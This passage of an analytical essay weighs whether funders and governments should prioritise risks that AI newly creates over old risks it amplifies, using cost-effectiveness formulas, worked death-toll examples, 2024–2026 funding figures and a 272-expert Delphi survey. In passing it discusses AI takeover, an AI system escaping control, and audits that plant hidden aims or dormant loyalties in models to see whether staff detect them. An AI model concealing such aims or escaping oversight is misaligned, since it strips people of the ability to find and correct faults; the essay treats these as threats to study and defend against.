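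One new risk can also make another more likely. Bales argues that if a few people already held most of the power, their AI systems would start with a large share of it, and taking the rest might require only a single strike. An AI would then need less ability to succeed, and less desire for power to think the attempt worthwhile. Bales mentions a similar explanation for why the Spanish conquered parts of South America, where power was concentrated, more easily than North America, where it was spread out. He presents his argument as support for existing arguments about takeover, since it gives no independent reason to expect AI to seek power.

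Kasirzadeh calls studying each kind of danger separately the "risk fragmentation problem", since it lets harms build up unnoticed in the gaps between them. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on this work to argue that models of existential risk from AI should include a wider range of causes. Chin analyses the risks separately but also gives an example that crosses several categories, in which an AI race leads an authoritarian government to use an AI-enabled cyberattack against another country's autonomous weapons.

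Separate categories are still useful for working out which actors lack which ingredients. But each verdict applies to a whole outcome, and the steps towards it may have different verdicts. An AI-assisted break-in makes an old risk worse when criminals use it for extortion, but it could also be a step in a new risk if an AI system used it to escape control. Adding up the rows of the table would therefore count some attacks more than once. It would also leave out the extra deaths when two disasters happen together.

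## What the answer should change in setting priorities

New risks are often neglected, permanent or easier to prevent early. Those can be good reasons for governments, charities and researchers to give new risks more money and staff than old risks that AI makes worse, but novelty by itself isn't a good reason.

### The case for and against favouring new risks

Institutions already handle many old risks. Health agencies look for outbreaks, software companies repair flaws, and diplomats maintain nuclear hotlines. But few countries, if any, have a body that checks whether an army's AI systems would help with a coup. Money spent on a problem that no institution handles may achieve more than the same money added to a large existing budget.

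People also have no experience with new risks. Engineers made flying safer by studying crashes, but people couldn't use what they learned from an AI takeover if it left them unable to act.

Early work may also shape rules that last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the last major agreement on outer space has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years, and that governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons. Governments could probably agree on limits more easily before their armies have bought thousands of these weapons.

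A death from an old cause is as bad as a death from a new one, so expected harm is a better guide than novelty. People have also tested many remedies for old risks. Officials can measure how well a vaccine works, but a safeguard against an AI takeover might be useless without anyone finding out in time. Early rules can fail too. The treaty banning biological weapons did not restrain the Soviet Union.

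The arguments for favouring new risks apply to only some new risks, and they also apply to some old ones. Lead poisoning, for example, is an ancient hazard. *Strategic Cause Selection*, by the large American charitable funder Coefficient Giving, says that lead kills more than 1.5 million people a year, yet philanthropists were spending only about $10 million to $15 million a year on it before 2024. A fund that Coefficient Giving launched in 2024 spent $42 million in its first year. A donor who assumed that old problems already had enough money would have overlooked lead poisoning.

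### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Some charitable funders compare problems by their importance (how much good it would do to solve them), tractability (how much progress extra resources would bring) and neglectedness (how few resources they already receive). According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, Holden Karnofsky developed this method around 2013. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in late 2014:

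good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

The brackets stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Multiplying them cancels everything except the good done and the extra dollars.

An extra $1 million is a 10 percent increase for a field that receives $10 million a year, but only a 0.1 percent increase for one that receives $1 billion. Coefficient Giving notes that cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives roughly 100 times as much research money, which is about twelve times as much per death.

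Novelty can affect how neglected and how tractable a problem is in this formula, but not how important it is. A new problem tends to be more neglected, because few people have started work on it. It can be less tractable, because nobody has a tested remedy, or more tractable, because governments haven't yet settled the rules. A funder who has counted these effects shouldn't add a bonus for novelty, since that would count the same advantages twice.

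How neglected a problem is can also be a misleading guide to its priority. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that uses the formula, gives this factor too much weight. The usual reason for preferring neglected problems is that the first dollars do the most good, but a half-built vaccine factory produces no vaccine. A funder who can estimate directly what the next million dollars would achieve doesn't need to know how much others are spending. Coefficient Giving now gives much more weight to importance than it did a decade ago, and somewhat less to tractability, which it found hard to judge a few years ahead.

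### One budget and two disasters

Disasters A and B, the invented examples from earlier, would each kill 10 million people. A causes 100,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 150,000 with it. B causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, all due to AI. Suppose a government could spend $100 million a year to remove either 2 percent of the risk from A or 20 percent of the risk from B.

A comes first, because a defence against it, such as a better vaccine, would work whether or not AI had helped to cause the disaster. The defence removes 2 percent of all 150,000 expected deaths a year from A, which saves 3,000 lives, while removing 20 percent of the expected deaths from B saves 2,000. B would come first if the government counted only the harm that AI adds, because AI adds 50,000 of the deaths from A, and removing 2 percent of those saves only 1,000 lives.

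The first calculation applied the counterfactual test to the risk but not to the remedy. The harm that AI adds is the right figure for deciding what AI companies should be held responsible for. A government choosing which remedies to buy should instead compare how many people would die with and without each one.

The formula gives the same result. Suppose the world already spends $5 billion a year on A and $50 million on B:

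| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved per 1% of the problem solved | 1,500 | 100 |
| Percentage solved per 1% increase in spending | 1 | 0.1 |
| Percentage increase in spending from $100 million | 2 | 200 |
| Lives saved per year (the product) | 3,000 | 2,000 |

B is 100 times as neglected as A, but A is 15 times as important and 10 times as tractable, which together outweigh B's advantage.

Changing a single number can reverse the ranking:

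| Change to the example | Lives saved by spending on A | Lives saved by spending on B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| The money removes 1% of A instead of 2% | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| The remedy for A works only on the part that AI adds | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Someone else has a 50% chance of paying for A's remedy anyway | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| The money removes 40% of B instead of 20% | 3,000 | 4,000 |
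| B's average yearly chance is 0.59% instead of 0.1% | 3,000 | 11,800 |

Governments already run programmes against old risks, so those risks are more likely to have another funder. The last row uses the earlier case in which analysts allowed for a small chance that B was far more likely than their main estimate. In that case, B is nearly four times as good a use of the money as A, but the small chance is a guess.

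### A remedy for each verdict

Knowing whether a risk is new or amplified is more useful for choosing a remedy than for deciding how much to spend. For amplified risks, a good first step is to strengthen existing institutions, because that also reduces harm unrelated to AI. Against pandemics, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends ultraviolet lights that disinfect indoor air, stocks of advanced protective equipment, and systems to identify and track new pathogens. These would help against natural influenza as well as a deliberately released pathogen. Fixing software flaws faster protects hospitals from criminals whether or not they use AI. A nuclear hotline is useful whether a false alarm comes from a satellite or an AI system.

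For newly accessible risks, AI supplies something the attacker lacks, so companies can help by limiting access to their strongest models. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier, s:

added harm = s × added harm under ordinary public access

The multiplier is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's online service, and less than 1 if only approved customers can. It can exceed 1 if the company publishes the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. If open access to the online service added 1,000 expected deaths a year, a multiplier of 0.1 would reduce that to 100, and a multiplier of 2 would raise it to 2,000. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplier has the weakest evidence of any part of their cyber model.

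Limiting access to a model can't prevent harm that would happen without AI, and it achieves less once another developer publishes a similar model. But a company can restrict a model within days, while a country may need years to replace the computers in its water plants, so access limits are most useful as temporary protection while defenders catch up.

New risks may need new institutions. To prevent a coup that uses armed AI systems, someone has to decide who may command them and what they should refuse to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a model instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. Someone has to decide how confident that model must be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before it refuses. A legislature would have more authority to decide this than the company that built the model.

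To prevent AI systems from taking control, developers need evidence that people can find and correct a fault even if the system hides it. Inspectors could test this by planting hidden aims in models and seeing whether a company's staff discover them. The experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues suggests that the staff would need access to the weights and training data.

Older defences can also help against new risks. Manual controls at a power station, for instance, would make it harder for an AI system to take over, even though engineers installed them for other reasons.

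### Where the money goes

Some funding for AI safety has grown very quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million so far |

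According to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), the organisation gave over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. It may therefore spend about as much on AI safety alone in 2026.

One funder's budget doesn't show how neglected a problem is. The table leaves out the large sums governments spend on disease control, and AI safety grants can help with old risks as well as new ones. But a donor who learned in 2024 that hardly anyone was funding AI safety should check again. Coefficient Giving now says its main constraint is staff time. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. Such speed is valuable if time is short, but it leaves less time to find out whether a project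 is likely to work.

Staffing figures are harder to find. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had six specialists in AI grants and four in nuclear grants going into 2026, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

The British government announced a package of AI spending in October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the total at £621 million, of which £415 million is for security. That includes £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, lists another £165 million for biosecurity and £120 million for the AI Security Institute. About 70 percent of the security money therefore goes to biological and cyber defence, where many of the dangers are older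 than AI.

The extra £120 million is large for AISI, which has over 100 technical staff and reports funding of £66 million per financial year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the growing concern to the security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This suggests that a new risk can stop being neglected soon after a frightening event.

Companies are paying for some of the work too. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide resources worth up to £200 million for the new biosecurity laboratory, twice what the government is putting in. OpenAI also contributed £5.6 million to a fund of over £27 million for research on keeping AI under control, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This adds to the funding but could make the work depend on companies whose products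 it is meant to check.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

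The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once assuming no new safeguards, and once assuming that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

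These five risks had the highest average severity without new safeguards:

| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
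| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with practical safeguards, environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) stayed above that level, as did three of the risks in the table.

The list mixes old and new dangers, and the differences in severity are too small to support a strict ranking. The categories also overlap. A model that helps someone make a pathogen could fall under dangerous capabilities or weapons, so adding the percentages would count some disasters twice.

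A one in five chance of catastrophe within five years is less extreme than it sounds, because the financial threshold is fairly low. A 20 percent rise in the cost of cybercrime would reach it, even if nobody died. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, partly because they defined a catastrophe as something closer to 800 million deaths.

The people who answered may also be more worried than most. They specialise in AI risk, some volunteered for the study, and experts in a field often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than forecasters with good track records do. About 79 percent were from Europe or North America. They answered before the incidents of 2026, which might have changed their views in either direction.

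Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which safeguards would work or what they would cost, which is the study's main limit for setting priorities. Practical safeguards cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, but from concentration of power by only about two fifths. This might mean that competition is easier to control. However, each expert could imagine different safeguards, so the difference is weak evidence about any particular policy. The study is useful for judging importance, but it provides little information about tractability and none about neglectedness.

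### Harm that nobody can undo

Counting deaths works for disasters that survivors can recover from, but it misses most of the harm if people permanently lose the ability to govern themselves. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that kills no one but puts all 8 billion people under a dictatorship that nobody can remove. On average, 8 million people a year would lose their political freedom.

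How to compare that with deaths is a moral question. If 100 people permanently losing their freedom is as bad as one death, B is equivalent to 80,000 deaths a year, and reducing it by 20 percent is equivalent to saving 16,000 lives, far more than the 3,000 saved by spending on A. If 1,000 people losing their freedom is as bad as one death, spending on B is equivalent to saving only 1,600 lives, and A comes first. Including future generations would make B much more important.

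Permanence is a good reason to give a risk extra weight. This will often favour new risks, since permanent dictatorship, permanent disempowerment and AI takeover are all new. But a new kind of computer worm might do only temporary damage, while nuclear war, an old risk, could harm people for generations.

Remedies can also be hard to undo. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of merging competing AI projects into one, which could reduce the pressure to neglect safety but could also give a few people control of the only leading project. A government that merged projects to prevent an AI takeover might make it easier for those people to seize power.

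### AI as protection against older risks

AI can also reduce old dangers, so slowing it down could lead to more deaths. Suppose AI helps scientists develop vaccines so quickly that the yearly chance of disaster A falls from 1.5 percent to 0.9 percent. Expected deaths would fall to 90,000 a year, 10,000 fewer than in a world without AI.

AI could also reduce risks in ways other than better medicine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI negotiators could examine two countries' secrets, report only the agreement they reached, and forget the rest. It also points to evidence that societies spend more on safety as they become richer, and AI could make them richer. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has shown that they will be large enough or arrive early enough to offset the new dangers.

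It would be best to speed up the protective uses of AI and restrict the dangerous ones, but the two can't always be separated. A model that predicts how a virus will evade the immune system could help both a vaccine designer and an attacker. Separating them is easier in areas such as indoor air and protective equipment, where better technology gives an attacker little help.

### Why not leave the other problems to future AI?

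*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that people should prepare for several challenges at once. It responds to the view that only control of AI matters. On that view, if developers fail to make superhuman AI do what people want, humanity loses power and nothing else matters, and if they succeed, the AI can solve the remaining problems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work can wait. Scientists gain little by searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. But some dangers may arrive before AI can help with them. A group could take over a country with moderately capable AI, and would then control the more capable systems that followed. Some solutions also take years to put in place, such as negotiating a treaty or electing different leaders.

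Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superhuman AI. Suppose the United States and China each fear that the other will get there first. Either might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting everything. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

The argument for urgency depends on AI causing extremely fast technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is more likely than not to happen this century and could begin within a decade. If they are wrong, some of the people who prepared could have spent their time better. They reply that much of the preparation requires little sacrifice. That is true of a rule that takes effect only after a trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, but not of a ban on a useful product.

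Trying to prepare for everything could also leave too few people working on each problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly answer this by recommending measures that help with many problems. For example, governments could let officials use the best AI models on sensitive work, and train those officials before a crisis. Their case is strongest for measures like these and for opportunities that will soon disappear, and weaker for expensive work on a distant problem that could wait.

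### Advice for a funder, a regulator and a researcher

A funder should estimate what the next million dollars would achieve, and ask whether someone else would pay if the funder didn't. For old risks, the funder should look for gaps in what governments already do, as Coefficient Giving did with lead. For new risks, the funder should favour work that must start early, such as designing checks on military AI before armies buy it. Where skilled people are scarcer than money, training more of them may do more good than another large grant. Splitting the budget between old and new risks would also be sensible, since the case for working on a new risk can depend on a probability that nobody can check.

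A regulator has a duty to the whole public, so it can't ignore a risk just because the money would do more good elsewhere. It should leave known hazards with the agencies that understand them and make a named body responsible for each new one. The experts in the Delphi study assigned most of the responsibility for reducing AI risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, but thought users and the public were the most exposed. A company that doesn't suffer the harm from an accident has too little reason to prevent it, so a regulator should require evidence of safety instead of relying on promises. It should also compare risks with their level before AI, because a baseline that rises over time can hide a growing danger. New rules should have review dates, since some will turn out to be mistakes.

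Researchers should look for questions whose answers could change a decision. Suppose analysts think there is a 99 percent chance that disaster B has a yearly probability of 0.1 percent, and a 1 percent chance that the figure is 5 percent. On average, spending on B would save 2,980 lives a year, slightly fewer than the 3,000 saved by spending on A, so they would choose A. A study that found B's true probability would probably not change that choice. But if the figure turned out to be 5 percent, switching to B would save 100,000 lives a year instead of 3,000. Doing the study first would therefore raise the average number of lives saved to 3,970 a year, a gain of 970.

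Several studies could help set priorities. Researchers could repeat the Active Site trial with current models, or run the nuclear crisis games with human players. They could test whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty that stays inactive for months. They could also add up what the world spends on each risk, since funders need that figure to judge which risks are neglected.
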